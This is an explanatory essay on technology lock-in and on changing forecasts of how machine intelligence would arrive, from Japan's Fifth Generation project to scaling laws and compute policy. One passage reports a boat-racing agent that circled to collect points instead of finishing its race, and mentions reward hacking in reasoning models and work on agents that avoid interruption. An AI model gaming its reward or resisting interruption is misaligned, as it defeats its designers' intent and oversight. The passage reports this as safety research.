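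The Navy was not first by chance, but the model can accommodate this. Arthur thought that in practice, people most often adopt a technology because it suits the conditions of the time, and remain locked in after conditions change. Suppose that in the worked example the first three adopters are all R and everyone after them is S. Every S-adopter then chooses A, which is the right choice given A's lead, but gets two points less than if the first three people had chosen B. The Navy's needs differed from an electricity company's much as R's preferences differ from S's. Graphics chips, which companies first developed for video games, later became important to AI by a similar route.

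Cowan's account of how light water won is stronger than the case for the alternatives. Britain built gas-cooled reactors and Canada built heavy-water reactors, but neither design received comparable investment. Any estimate of what they would have cost after equal development is an engineering judgement that nobody has been able to test.

### The evidence against market mistakes

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis rejected the idea that markets often choose badly. They began with the keyboard, and in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) found virtually no evidence that QWERTY was inferior to Dvorak's layout. Puffert agrees that the dramatic claims in David's article came from dubious experiments. The ergonomic studies that Liebowitz and Margolis cited gave Dvorak an advantage of only 2% to 6%, though Donald Norman, a leading authority on ergonomics, put it at about 10%.

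Even a real advantage of that size may not justify switching. If retraining took 100 hours (an invented figure), a typist who became 5% faster would need 2,000 hours of typing, or about a year of full-time work, to make up the lost time. A child who has never typed has nothing to relearn, but will still find QWERTY keyboards nearly everywhere.

The critics' evidence is weaker on how QWERTY became dominant. They argued that makers of rival machines could have trained typists themselves. But Puffert points out that they did not show that any manufacturer had done so on a large scale, while David had shown that independent schools taught QWERTY. So history may well have determined the layout, even if the result did little harm.

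Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan later looked for lock-in to an inferior product in laboratory markets and found no cases, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). This counts against the idea that an early lead alone is enough to cause lock-in. However, a few people in a laboratory can change platforms together much more easily than all the typists and employers in a country can.

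The video recorder was the other popular example. Many people believed that Sony's Betamax was better than JVC's VHS and lost because of an early accident. Liebowitz and Margolis (1995), in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, found that the two formats were technically very similar except for the size of the cassette. Sony wanted a cassette no bigger than a paperback, which at first held only an hour of recording. VHS used a larger cassette with more tape, so it could always record for longer at the same picture quality.

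Sony also had the early lead. It started selling Betamax in 1975 and had the American market almost to itself for nearly two years. In the summer of 1977, RCA introduced a VHS machine that could record for four hours, for $1,000. Zenith, which sold Betamax machines under its own name, cut its price to $996, but VHS was outselling Betamax within months. These facts don't fit the simple theory that the first product to get ahead wins.

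Feedback still mattered later. Puffert cites research by Cusumano and colleagues, who found that manufacturers and distributors increasingly backed VHS because they saw others doing so, and that video shops then reinforced its lead. Recording time may have put VHS ahead, and feedback may then have made it almost completely dominant.

### Three degrees of path dependence

Liebowitz and Margolis argued that economists were using one term for three different claims. They classified the claims by degree and argued that evidence for the weaker ones made the strongest sound plausible.

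| Degree | What happens | Can it defeat a forecast? | Is there an avoidable mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | An early choice persists, and the result is as good as any alternative | Yes | No |
| Second | The result is worse than an alternative, but nobody could have known that at the time | Yes | No |
| Third | The result is worse, although people knew of something better and had a feasible way to get it | Yes | Yes |

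All three degrees limit forecasting. Someone who predicts that the best technology will win cannot choose between two equally good ones. If people choose under a mistaken belief, a forecaster would have to know the mistake in advance, or, in Liebowitz and Margolis's phrase, "the history of our ignorance". Only the third degree implies that somebody could have done better. A forecaster can therefore accept most of their criticism of the keyboard story and still be unable to predict which technology will dominate. The criticism matters more to a government that wants to correct the market.

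They thought that third-degree cases were rare because somebody would usually profit from preventing them. Their argument uses Arthur's second table, where B starts badly but improves quickly. If each figure in the table applies to the next ten adopters, the first hundred people would gain 1,450 points from A or 1,750 from B. A company that owned B would have to offer the first ten people 6 points each to match A, and the next ten 3 points each. After that, B is at least as good as an untried A. The company could therefore establish B with about 90 points in subsidies, then charge later users for some of the benefit. A's owner could offer subsidies too, but would have less to gain from winning.

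This is a good answer to Arthur's model, because he assumed that nobody owned the technologies. But the company would need to know the later columns of the table before B had any users. If it doesn't, the market may lock in to A, and Liebowitz and Margolis would classify the result as second-degree. Puffert regards imperfect foresight as normal for new products, and notes that the examples economists usually cite involve it. The two sides therefore disagree more about whether an unforeseeable loss should be called inefficient than about what markets do.

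Britain's coal wagons may be the best candidate for the third degree. British railways carried coal in very small wagons until the middle of the twentieth century, long after larger ones had become practical. Puffert reports an estimate by the historian Peter Scott that modern wagons would have cut the relevant operating costs by about 56% and given society a return of about 24% a year. But collieries and other private owners held many of the old wagons, and regulations required railways either to carry them at set rates or to pay high compensation. A railway would also have saved little until most of the old wagons were gone. They were replaced only after the government nationalised the coal industry and the railways. People knew of the better technology, but Scott did not estimate what it would have cost to change the rules earlier, so nobody can be sure that the mistake was avoidable in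 Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

David gave his fullest reply later, in *At last, a remedy for chronic QWERTY-skepticism!* (1999). He argued that path dependence would matter even if every outcome were efficient, because economists also want to explain why one outcome occurred and who gained from it. He explained that a "historical accident" need not be random or irrational. It can be a deliberate decision made for reasons unrelated to its long-run effects, which describes the Navy's choice of reactor.

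David also thought the burden of proof fell on anyone who believed that a market with strong network or learning effects had reached an efficient result. Economic theory gives reason to expect such a result only under certain conditions, which these effects violate. He considered it circular to argue that a better keyboard would have succeeded because somebody would have profited from it. Even if switching is no longer worthwhile, people may still have lost out in earlier decades.

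David is right that market success is not evidence of quality in these cases. But his argument gives no reason to presume that QWERTY is inferior, and his 1985 article had called it the wrong system. Liebowitz and Margolis have the better evidence on that narrower claim.

### Collingridge's dilemma

Arthur advised governments to tilt the market early, while a small subsidy can still have an effect. He limited this advice to cases where the government has a clear favourite, but at that stage it seldom has good grounds for one. David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, had already described this problem, now called the *Collingridge dilemma*, in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early in a technology's life, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to know what to change. By the time they do, so much else depends on the technology that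 changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol fits the dilemma fairly well. Fuel companies began adding lead in the 1920s to stop engines from knocking, and car makers then designed engines that relied on the improved fuel. By the 1970s the evidence that lead harmed people was much stronger, but refineries and millions of cars depended on it. The United States began phasing it out that decade and did not finish for road vehicles until 1996. But ignorance only partly explains the delay. Several public-health experts had warned about lead poisoning in the 1920s, when a ban would have been far cheaper, and a government committee decided that the evidence did not justify a ban.

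Better forecasts would weaken the dilemma, but Collingridge doubted that anyone could predict a technology's social effects well enough, so he concentrated on keeping the cost of change low. He argued that decision-makers should prefer options whose errors they can discover quickly and correct cheaply, and should keep looking for errors after they have chosen. They should be wary of projects that take many years to build or that work well only if one forecast is right. A large nuclear programme does badly by this standard, since its planners may have committed most of the money before the first plant has run long enough for its faults to show.

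An invented example shows why this can work without a precise forecast. Option X is worth 100 if things go well and nothing if they go badly, because nobody can reverse it. Option Y is worth 90 if things go well and 60 if they go badly, because people can change course. If *p* is the probability that things go badly, X is worth 100 × (1 − *p*) on average and Y is worth 90 − 30*p*, so Y is better whenever *p* is above one in seven. Two planners who put the risk at 20% and 60% should therefore both choose Y. Modern planning methods develop this idea much further.

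Flexibility means giving up some benefits, and increasing returns make that loss larger. In the first worked example, if a government keeps the market evenly split for 100 adopters, the next R-adopter gets 60 points from A, compared with 110 if all 100 had chosen A. Arthur recognised this loss too, and warned that exploring many unknown technologies can be as wasteful as being stuck with a poor one. Collingridge's remedy is most attractive where a mistake would do great damage and an alternative is cheap to maintain, such as through a small research programme.

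The remedy also complicates the distinction Liebowitz and Margolis drew between avoidable and unavoidable losses. In a second-degree case, nobody knew at the time which technology would turn out better. But people may have known that they couldn't tell, and may have been able to choose something easier to reverse. If they could have kept their options open at a reasonable price, locking themselves in was an avoidable mistake, whichever technology later proved better.

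## Expected routes to machine intelligence, 1981 to 2017

In 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) announced a ten-year project of the kind Collingridge distrusted, one that would succeed only if a single forecast was right. The ministry expected the computers of the 1990s to reason with knowledge as well as process data. Specialists would write down what they knew in logical form, and purpose-built hardware would quickly draw conclusions from it. MITI therefore expected hand-written knowledge to be the key driver, and its policy lever was public money for a new kind of computer. It called these machines the fifth generation because the first four had been built from vacuum tubes, transistors, integrated circuits and microprocessors.

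### Programs made of axioms

A new institute in Tokyo, ICOT, ran the project from April 1982 and based it on *logic programming*. A logic program is a set of axioms, and a computer runs it by proving a statement from them. Suppose the axioms include three facts: David is a parent of Clara, Ben is a parent of Clara, and Anna is a parent of Ben. They also include a rule that X is a grandparent of Z if some Y is a parent of Z and X is a parent of Y. To find a grandparent of Clara, the computer applies the rule and looks for a parent of Clara. It finds David first, but no fact gives a parent of David, so it goes back and tries Ben, whose parent is Anna. Each match between a question and a fact or rule is one logical inference. This search takes four, including the unsuccessful try with David.

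The best-known language for logic programming was Prolog, which grew out of work by Alain Colmerauer in France and Robert Kowalski in Britain in the early 1970s. A typical workstation of the early 1980s made about 100,000 inferences a second. ICOT wanted a machine that could make between 100 million and 1 billion. It planned to have hundreds of processors work on a proof together, so that they could explore different branches at the same time.

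Backing up is hard to coordinate across many processors, and ICOT gave it up. ICOT's core language, KL1, was inspired by a design that the computer scientist Ehud Shapiro developed during a visit. A program in this style commits to the first rule whose conditions hold, so it might settle on David and never find Anna. *Fifty Years of Prolog and Beyond* (2022) argues that KL1 lost an essential part of Prolog's elegance and usefulness, which may have reduced the project's influence.

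ICOT still reached its speed target. *What is PIM?*, an ICOT description, gives a speed of about 250 million steps a second for a 512-processor machine running a simple program that joins lists. The American computer scientists Edward Feigenbaum and Howard Shrobe later put the measured speed at 150 million in *The Japanese National Fifth Generation Project* (1993). According to Ishikawa's *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (1993), the project cost ¥54.15 billion, or about $417 million, and employed about 100 young engineers. In a typical year, it spent less than 1% of what Japan's electronics industry spent on research and development.

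### Western governments follow

Feigenbaum had pioneered *expert systems*, programs that apply rules taken from human specialists. His 1983 book with the science writer Pamela McCorduck, *The Fifth Generation*, predicted that such programs would dominate computing by the 1990s and that the United States would fall behind without an organised effort of its own.

Several such efforts were already starting. American companies formed a research consortium in Texas, the Microelectronics and Computer Technology Corporation (MCC). The US Defense Department began its Strategic Computing Initiative, which spent about a billion dollars over ten years. Its goals included self-driving vehicles. Britain set up the £350 million Alvey programme. The European Community launched the joint research programme ESPRIT, and three European computer makers opened a shared laboratory in Munich.

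John McCarthy, a founder of AI research, was much less impressed. In his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983), he called parallel machines for logic programming a straightforward engineering task and had little doubt that ICOT would build them. He was more doubtful that computers would process knowledge intelligently within ten years. He thought some goals, such as common sense, needed "fundamental scientific discoveries that cannot be scheduled in advance". When he visited ICOT and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one". He did not think the problem suited engineers on three-year loans from computer companies.

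McCarthy also warned against answering Japan with a programme like Apollo, whose managers could cut anything outside the plan because they knew at the start roughly what they needed. In AI, nobody could tell which research would be relevant. He wanted funders to choose among researchers' own proposals. He pointed out that the integrated circuits of 1983 came from an approach the government had refused to support in 1960.

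Gaines (1984), in *Perspectives on Fifth Generation Computing*, reviewed earlier forecasts of this kind. In 1974 the forecaster Withington predicted that the fifth generation would rely on magnetic bubbles and laser holograms, but improved semiconductors superseded bubble memory. His forecast of how the machines would be used, which he summed up as "action aids", was more accurate. Gaines concluded that social needs develop continuously and can be projected, whereas engineers meet them with whatever technology is available and may change it abruptly.

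Gaines's own projections had the same weakness. For 1988 to 1995, he listed optical logic and organic processing elements, neither of which replaced silicon. He also dismissed *neural networks* as part of an "oversell" that AI researchers had left behind in the 1960s. These networks learn by adjusting the strengths of connections between many simple units.

### Faster ordinary chips and learning from data

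A special-purpose computer competes with ordinary computers that keep getting faster. If it starts out ten times faster and ordinary processors double in speed every 18 months, it loses its lead in about five years. Its makers also sell too few machines to pay for frequent redesigns. Ordinary workstations soon became faster than ICOT's single-user machines. ICOT's large parallel machines did better, and its *Overview of The Fifth Generation Computer Systems Project* still described them in 1992 as the most powerful in the world for processing symbols. But hardly anyone outside the project had a use for them. Feigenbaum and Shrobe report that the applications never got beyond demonstrations, and that the computer makers lost interest in a system tied to a language outside the mainstream. Hewitt (2009) writes in *Inconsistency Robustness in Logic Programs* that the companies refused to turn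 the hardware into products.

In June 1992 the Japanese government offered to give away the software from its Fifth Generation project. The New York Times wrote that the project's technical path had seemed wise in 1982 but no longer matched the industry's direction. Watkins reproduces the story in *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*.

That month MITI also heard from invited evaluators. Shapiro (1992), in *Report*, described the meeting as "well-orchestrated psychological warfare" by logic programmers who wanted the ministry to keep ICOT open. Their praise for the software was to be expected, so their doubts about the hardware are more telling. Most thought the hardware would matter less in the long run, and some called the heavy spending on it a mistake. Tärnlund, in *FGCS Project Evaluation Report*, admired the machines but thought the project could have achieved several of its results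 with commercially available equipment.

The forecast about knowledge would have failed even with cheaper hardware, because people write rules slowly and have to revise them whenever the facts change. MCC ran into this problem with Cyc, a project Douglas Lenat began there in 1984 to give computers common sense by writing it down. His team wrote millions of statements and was still adding to them decades later.

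Learning from examples avoided much of this labour. Around 1990, researchers at IBM built a translation system without writing rules of grammar. They used the proceedings of the Canadian parliament, which exist in both English and French. The system estimated from matching sentences how likely each English word was to correspond to each French one, then looked for the most probable translation. More text improved the system without requiring more linguists. IBM had already used similar methods successfully in speech recognition, and they spread further as the internet supplied more text.

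The programmes of the 1980s produced some useful results. ICOT reported that its theorem prover ran 220 times faster on 256 processors than on one, which was good evidence that parallel reasoning could work. The Munich laboratory's ways of combining Prolog with methods from operations research helped to found constraint programming, which companies now use for timetables and delivery routes. Treleaven, in *Report on the Success of Japan's Fifth Generation Project*, thought the main effect abroad was on how governments organised research. ESPRIT brought together European companies and universities, which had previously had very little contact even within one country, and the European Union's research programmes today descend from it. The New York Times credited the Japanese project with training hundreds of engineers, perhaps thousands. Most of these benefits did not depend on hand-written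 knowledge being the right driver of AI.

### What people expected between 2000 and 2017

After the Fifth Generation project, no government committed as heavily to a single route to machine intelligence, and researchers disagreed about which route was most likely to succeed. In a survey published in 2014, Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked AI experts which research approaches would contribute most to human-level AI. *Should attention be all we need?* (Fishman and Hancox-Li, 2022) reports that almost half chose cognitive science and 39% chose artificial neural networks. Respondents could choose several approaches, but large language models were not among the options.

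**Hand-designed programs that improve themselves.** Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, thought a small team might write a program that could understand and improve its own code. Each improvement would help it find the next, so progress could be very sudden. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber formalized the idea in 2003. His "Gödel machine" rewrites itself only after proving that the change will increase its expected reward.

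If AI arrived this way, its designers would need to know beforehand which goals and rules of reasoning would survive many rewrites. Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described one obstacle in 2013. They considered a program that acts only when it can prove the action is safe, and that tries to build a successor with the same rule. The program cannot foresee every proof the successor will find, so it needs a general assurance that whatever the successor proves is true. By Löb's theorem, a formal system that can prove "if this statement is provable in the system, it is true" can also prove the statement itself. A program that accepted the assurance for every statement could therefore prove anything, including falsehoods. The simple solution is to trust only successors with weaker rules of proof, but then each generation would reason a little less well than the one before.

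On this route the scarce input was insight, and an ordinary computer might be enough to run the result. Controls on chips would have looked pointless, and people worried more about a secret project suddenly getting far ahead. Language models, by contrast, get their billions of parameters from training, and nobody writes down the rules by which they reason, so there is little for a proof to start from. Researchers now spend more effort on examining the insides of trained networks and testing how they behave. MIRI announced in 2024 that it would put policy and public communication ahead of technical research. Sudden self-improvement is still a concern, but the usual scenario now involves AI systems that do a large company's research, which requires a lot of compute.

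**Brain emulation.** Anders Sandberg and Bostrom described in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008) how one might copy a particular person's brain into a computer. Technicians would preserve the brain, cut it into extremely thin slices and photograph each one in enough detail to trace the connections between neurons. Software would reconstruct the network from the images, and a computer would simulate it. Running the simulation would take about 10<sup>18</sup> FLOP a second if simple models of neurons were good enough, 10<sup>22</sup> if it had to include the electrical behaviour inside each cell, and 10<sup>25</sup> if it also had to include much of the chemistry. If computers double in speed every 18 months, going from the lowest figure to the highest takes about 35 years, so a forecaster who predicted computer speeds correctly could still miss the date by decades.

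Emulation raised different policy questions from self-improving programs. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom asked whether funders should try to speed it up. An emulated person would at least start with human motives, but partial knowledge of the brain might first let engineers build machines that used the brain's methods but lacked human motives, which he considered more dangerous. In *The Age of Em* (2016), the economist Robin Hanson analyzed an economy in which anybody could copy a skilled worker for the price of a computer. He expected enormous growth, with wages close to the cost of running a copy. Property and the legal status of copies would then become urgent issues.

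Neuroscience has advanced more slowly than these plans assumed. In 2024 researchers published the complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. Hanson's argument about wages has held up better than the brain-copying route, since a company can also copy a language model cheaply. His questions about identity and inheritance look much less pressing now, because they mostly concern copies of actual people.

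**Agents trained by reward in games.** In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives a score and adjusts itself to score higher. In 2013 DeepMind, a London company, used this method to train a neural network to play Atari games, giving it only the screen and the score. Its Go program beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. Many researchers then expected progress to come from agents in ever richer simulated worlds.

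An agent can score highly without doing what its designers want. OpenAI trained one on a boat-racing game that awarded points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and circled there, catching fire and crashing into other boats. It never finished the race, yet it scored about 20% more than human players. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), by Dario Amodei, Chris Olah and colleagues, made such failures a research topic. It also covered agents that do damage while pursuing a goal and agents that cause accidents while exploring. Other researchers studied how people could interrupt an agent without teaching it to avoid interruption.

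In 2017, Paul Christiano and colleagues showed people pairs of short video clips of an agent and asked which was better. A second network learned to predict the answers, and its predictions became the agent's score. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons, a task for which nobody had managed to write a good score by hand. Five years later, OpenAI used the same method to turn a text predictor into an assistant that follows instructions.

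Language models learn much of what people want before they are trained by reward, so research on agents that start from nothing became less urgent. Misleading scores became a pressing problem again once developers began to train reasoning models by reward. Christiano's method may have transferred best of all the safety research in this period, probably because it assumed so little about the system. It only required people to compare two outputs, which could be paragraphs as well as backflips. The work on proofs assumed much more about the machine's design.

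### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) argues in *The Hardware Lottery* that neural networks took so long to succeed because the available machines did not suit them. Hooker says an idea wins the hardware lottery when it succeeds because it fits existing hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals.

Most of the algorithms were ready by 1989. *Backpropagation* calculates how much each connection in a network contributed to an error, so that a computer can adjust all of them. Researchers had invented it more than once since the 1960s, and by then had combined it with a layered design for recognising images. But a single layer linking 1,000 units to 1,000 others needs a million multiplications for every example. None depends on another's result, so a machine could in principle do them all at once. An ordinary processor of the time worked through instructions roughly one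 by one and often had to wait for data from memory.

The parallel computers that reached users in the 1980s, including ICOT's, were mostly built to run Prolog and Lisp, the languages used for AI systems based on hand-written knowledge. Some groups designed chips for neural networks, but they could not keep paying for new versions because consumers were not buying the chips.

People who bought hardware for video games unintentionally funded the chips later used for neural networks. Gaines had argued in 1984 that only consumers could absorb the chip industry's growing output, and he listed high-resolution graphics and the simulation of "fantasy worlds" among the things they might want. This part of his forecast was accurate, although he did not connect it with neural networks. A graphics chip does the same simple operation on many pixels at once, and the multiplications in a neural network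 can be done in much the same way. Researchers began to use graphics chips for this in the 2000s. Hooker compares a 2012 Google experiment that used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats with one a year later that did the same task with a handful of graphics chips.

The result that changed most people's minds came in 2012, at an annual contest using ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs. Programs had to sort pictures into 1,000 categories, and each could make five guesses per picture. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton trained a network with 60 million parameters on 1.2 million photographs. Training took less than a week on two graphics chips of a kind sold to gamers. The right answer was missing from the network's five guesses 15.3% of the time, against 26.2% for the runner-up.

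McCarthy was right that nobody could schedule progress on common sense, but he expected that progress to depend on new ideas. Some of the most important ideas were already old when suitable chips and enough data became available.

Hooker's account explains the delay convincingly, but it is less clear that luck decided the final outcome. In Arthur's model, a large enough lead is permanent, whereas neural networks were behind for about thirty years and then became dominant. Parallel chips also did not depend entirely on games, since the whole industry turned to parallel processing once single processors stopped getting much faster. Without video games, the lack of cheap hardware might have held neural networks back for several more years, but probably not forever.

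Hooker is more worried about the next idea, because chip makers now design for the networks that already make money, and an unusual approach can fail for reasons unrelated to its merits. One example is *capsule networks*, which are designed to track how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very badly on chips built for today's networks. Nobody knows whether they would have worked well on hardware designed for them, and Hooker concedes that such questions are hard to answer.

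### Measuring whether AI research has narrowed

If success attracts money and better tools to one approach, the variety of research should fall. Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2022), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, tested this on a public archive of scientific articles. They took 1.84 million articles posted up to August 2020, picked out the ones about AI, and used a program to group the words in the abstracts into topics, keeping 557 after removing vague ones.

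They used three measures of diversity. *Balance* is high when research is spread evenly over the topics. The *Weitzman* measure adds up how different the topics are from one another and ignores how many articles each one has. The *Rao-Stirling* measure combines the two considerations:

diversity = sum of *p*<sub>i</sub> × *p*<sub>j</sub> × *d*<sub>ij</sub> over all pairs of topics

Here *p*<sub>i</sub> and *p*<sub>j</sub> are the shares of research on two topics, and *d*<sub>ij</sub> is the distance between them, which is small if the same articles often discuss both. Two equally popular topics at a distance of 0.8 give a diversity of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 0.2. If one of them grows to 90% of the research, diversity falls to about 0.07. If they stay equally popular but the distance between them shrinks to 0.2, diversity falls to 0.05.

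Balance and Rao-Stirling diversity rose strongly after 2012 and stayed flat from 2017, while the Weitzman measure levelled off earlier. Klinger and colleagues repeated the analysis with other methods and again found a rise followed by a plateau, with a decline in some versions. The first years of the neural-network boom therefore made AI research more varied, at least in its subjects. "Narrowing" is a strong word for what came next.

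Company research was less varied than other research on every measure when the samples were of equal size. It focused more on neural networks and the computing behind them, and less on health or ethics. A closer comparison of 188 organisations gave weaker evidence. Companies' research was narrower in all twelve versions that used balance or Rao-Stirling diversity, but in nine of them the difference could have been due to chance. Famous universities such as Stanford and MIT were among the narrowest organisations, along with Google and Microsoft.

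A measure based on topics can also miss lock-in. It could stay level while methods became nearly uniform, because articles on tumours, traffic and translation count as three distant topics even if all of them use the same kind of network. Fishman and Hancox-Li describe this kind of convergence. Around 2015, neural networks displaced other machine-learning methods. Then the *transformer*, a network design that Google researchers introduced for translation in 2017, replaced the separate designs used for images and for language. The data end more than two years before ChatGPT, so they don't cover the period when language models attracted most of the money.

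Klinger and colleagues see a case for public policy to protect diversity, but they admit that governments would lack information and struggle to match private spending.

### Sutton's case for general methods

Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, drew a different conclusion from the same history. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that general methods that use more and more compute, specifically search and learning, are ultimately the most effective by a wide margin.

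Sutton cites a pattern from several fields. Researchers build their own understanding of a problem into a program, which is satisfying and helps at first, but progress levels off. Meanwhile compute gets cheaper, and somebody succeeds with a simpler method that can use it. In chess, the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search, which disappointed people who had tried to encode how good players think. Statistical methods likewise overtook methods built on human knowledge in speech recognition, as neural networks did in vision. Sutton attributes the repeated mistake to the length of research projects. Compute grows enormously over twenty years but hardly changes over a year or two, so researchers see human knowledge as the best way to improve their programs.

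The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied that people had not stopped supplying knowledge. The network that won in 2012 scanned every part of a picture with the same pattern detector, because its designers knew that a cat is still a cat when it moves to the left. People had also labelled all the photographs. Sutton could answer that these are small additions compared with a rulebook on cats, and that transformers later did well on images with less built-in structure. But Brooks's point shows that "general" is a matter of degree, and it is easier to say afterwards which methods were general enough.

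Sutton's reasoning favoured learning over Cyc, and would have been useful to a funder in 1984. But nobody could have used it in 2017 to predict language models, because game-playing agents also learned and used a great deal of compute. Sutton does not regard language models as the final winner. He and David Silver of DeepMind argued in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that systems trained on human text will reach a limit, and that the next ones will learn mostly from the results of their own actions.

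### Telling chance from convergence

If the present approach won by luck, slightly different events might have led to another one, and policies that assume AI will keep depending on what drives it today could fail after another chance event. If many different starting points would have led to the present approach, compute is a safer basis for policy. Researchers can still rerun parts of the competition between approaches, even though the history itself happened only once.

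One way to test whether a design won only because it suited existing chips is to train it and its rivals with the same number of arithmetic operations. Such a design should lose its advantage, since this comparison ignores how fast the chips carry out each operation. If the advantage remains and grows with scale, that points to convergence, because anyone with enough compute would have had a reason to switch. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* compared transformers this way with LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, and found that the transformer's advantage grew with scale.

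However, the older design had not had years of improvement by thousands of people. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025), Maximilian Beck and colleagues tested a modernised LSTM at sizes from 80 million to 7 billion parameters, and it made smaller errors than transformers for the same training compute. If this holds for the largest models, the transformer's dominance owes a good deal to timing.

The training task may be replaceable too. In *Large Language Diffusion Models* (2025), Shen Nie and colleagues trained a model to fill in hidden words anywhere in a passage instead of predicting the next word. The 8-billion-parameter model roughly matched a conventional model of the same size from Meta.

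These experiments suggest that accidents influenced the details of the winning approach, but they don't test its core, because every model in them is a large neural network trained on a huge amount of text. A better test of convergence would compare that core with something quite different, such as a system that reasons with explicit rules or learns from very little data. If such a system were equally capable and took much less compute to build, it would be strong evidence that luck decided the winner. Nobody has produced one, but comparable sums haven't been spent on trying. Cowan's critics and supporters face the same difficulty with the reactors that lost to light water.

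## From user data to chips, 2018 to 2026

By 2018 most people agreed that neural networks trained on large datasets were the best available approach to AI, but they disagreed about which input would limit further progress. Kai-Fu Lee made the best-known case that it was data in his book *AI Superpowers*, published that September. Lee had done AI research at Apple and Microsoft and run Google's business in China before becoming a venture capitalist.

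### China as the Saudi Arabia of data

Lee argued that an "Age of Discovery" had given way to an "Age of Implementation", as Pressman and Chandler recounted in *How China's Rise as AI Superpower Could Reshape the World* (2018). Researchers had already made the great breakthrough, deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. The remaining work was to apply it to one industry after another, which competent engineers could do. In a talk that the Council on Foreign Relations published as *The Artificial Intelligence Race and the New World Order*, Lee estimated that there were perhaps a thousand top researchers, and thought that Americans in this group outnumbered Chinese by ten to one. But China had more of the hundred thousand or so ordinary experts, and many more engineers with some AI training. He thought a company could improve its AI more by collecting data than by hiring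 "three brilliant scientists".

Kai-Fu Lee estimated that a Chinese company would collect about ten times as much data as an equivalent American one, because it had three to four times as many users and each left three to four times as much data. People in China paid, ordered food and hired bicycles by phone. The slides for Lee's *The Era of AI* give China 10 times as many food deliveries as the United States, 50 times the mobile payments and 300 times the shared bicycle rides. They describe a loop in which data improves a product, the better product attracts users, and the users bring in more data as well as revenue to pay for scientists and machines. These are increasing returns of the kind Brian Arthur had modelled, so an early lead in users could become permanent.

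Lee told a forum in Beijing that if data was the oil of the AI era, China was its Saudi Arabia. *China Is to Data What Saudi Arabia Is to Oil* (Gao and Wu, 2018) reports his prediction that China would catch up with the United States in five years. Pressman and Chandler give the book's longer-term forecast, that China would be ahead within a decade.

This account fit most commercial AI at the time. A lender learns to predict defaults from its own past loans, and a delivery company learns to plan routes from its own deliveries. A rival cannot download either dataset. Lee could also point out that the most valuable companies in speech recognition, machine translation, face recognition and drones were all Chinese.

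Lee was open about his assumption that no "deep learning 2.0" was coming, which was the premise most likely to fail. He counted only one real breakthrough in 62 years of AI research and didn't know how likely another was in the next ten. If another came, he expected the United States to lead. The transformer had already appeared a year before his book. Lee's slides also listed "single domain" among the five premises of AI, meaning that each system learns one task from data about that task. Language models soon made this premise false.

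### Training on general text

A language model learns from text that is mostly unrelated to the tasks its users later give it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, used 20.3 million web pages linked from the discussion site Reddit, keeping only links with at least three points from other users. Anyone could have collected those pages, including a company with no customers. To predict what comes next in them, a model has to learn some grammar, history and programming.

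Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, trained many models of different sizes on different amounts of text. They measured each model's *loss*, which is lower when the model gives a higher probability to the word or piece of a word that actually comes next. These pieces are called *tokens*. The loss followed a *scaling law*, a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, data and compute. For compute the formula is

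*L* = (*C*<sub>0</sub>/*C*)<sup>0.050</sup>

where *L* is the loss, *C* is training compute spent as efficiently as possible, and *C*<sub>0</sub> is a constant. One more order of magnitude of compute multiplies the loss by 10<sup>−0.050</sup>, or 0.89, so it cuts the loss by about 11%. For example, a loss of 3.0 falls to 2.67. The typical probability that the model gives to the right token then rises from 5.0% to 6.9%. Halving the loss takes 2<sup>20</sup> times as much compute, or about a million times.

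These improvements were expensive but very regular. The relation held over eight orders of magnitude of compute, and changes to the network's shape hardly mattered. A company could therefore estimate the loss of a much larger model before paying to train it, but could not estimate the effect of hiring three brilliant scientists. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds a floor below which the loss cannot fall, and treats the relation as a local fit to data that need not hold everywhere. A company also can't tell from a lower loss which new tasks a model will be able to do.

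The same paper's formula for data supports Lee less than it first appears to. If a model is large enough to make use of the text, ten times as much text cuts the loss by about 20%, nearly twice the gain from ten times the compute. But training takes about six FLOP per parameter for each token, so training the same model on ten times as many tokens also takes ten times the compute. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) discusses the related puzzle of why Kaplan and colleagues recommended spending mainly on model size when the loss falls faster with data. By their calculation, a developer with ten times the compute should train a model 5.4 times as large on only 1.9 times as much text. If that was right, text would stay plentiful for years while developers ran short of chips.

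OpenAI tested this in May 2020 with GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters as its predecessor and took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP to train. GPT-3 could often do a new task from a few examples in the user's request, with no further training. According to CSET's *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, 88% of readers thought some of its text was convincingly human. A company that wanted a translator or a customer-service program no longer had to start by collecting thousands of examples from its own users.

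### A policy based on a hypothesis

Ben Buchanan drew the policy conclusion that summer in *Foreign Affairs*. In the article's opening, which CSET reproduces, he argued that China's government already collected huge amounts of data and its companies were making notable progress in algorithms, but that the United States and its allies controlled the most advanced chips. Without fast processors, he argued, progress in AI would stop. He called compute "a powerful point of leverage between nations".

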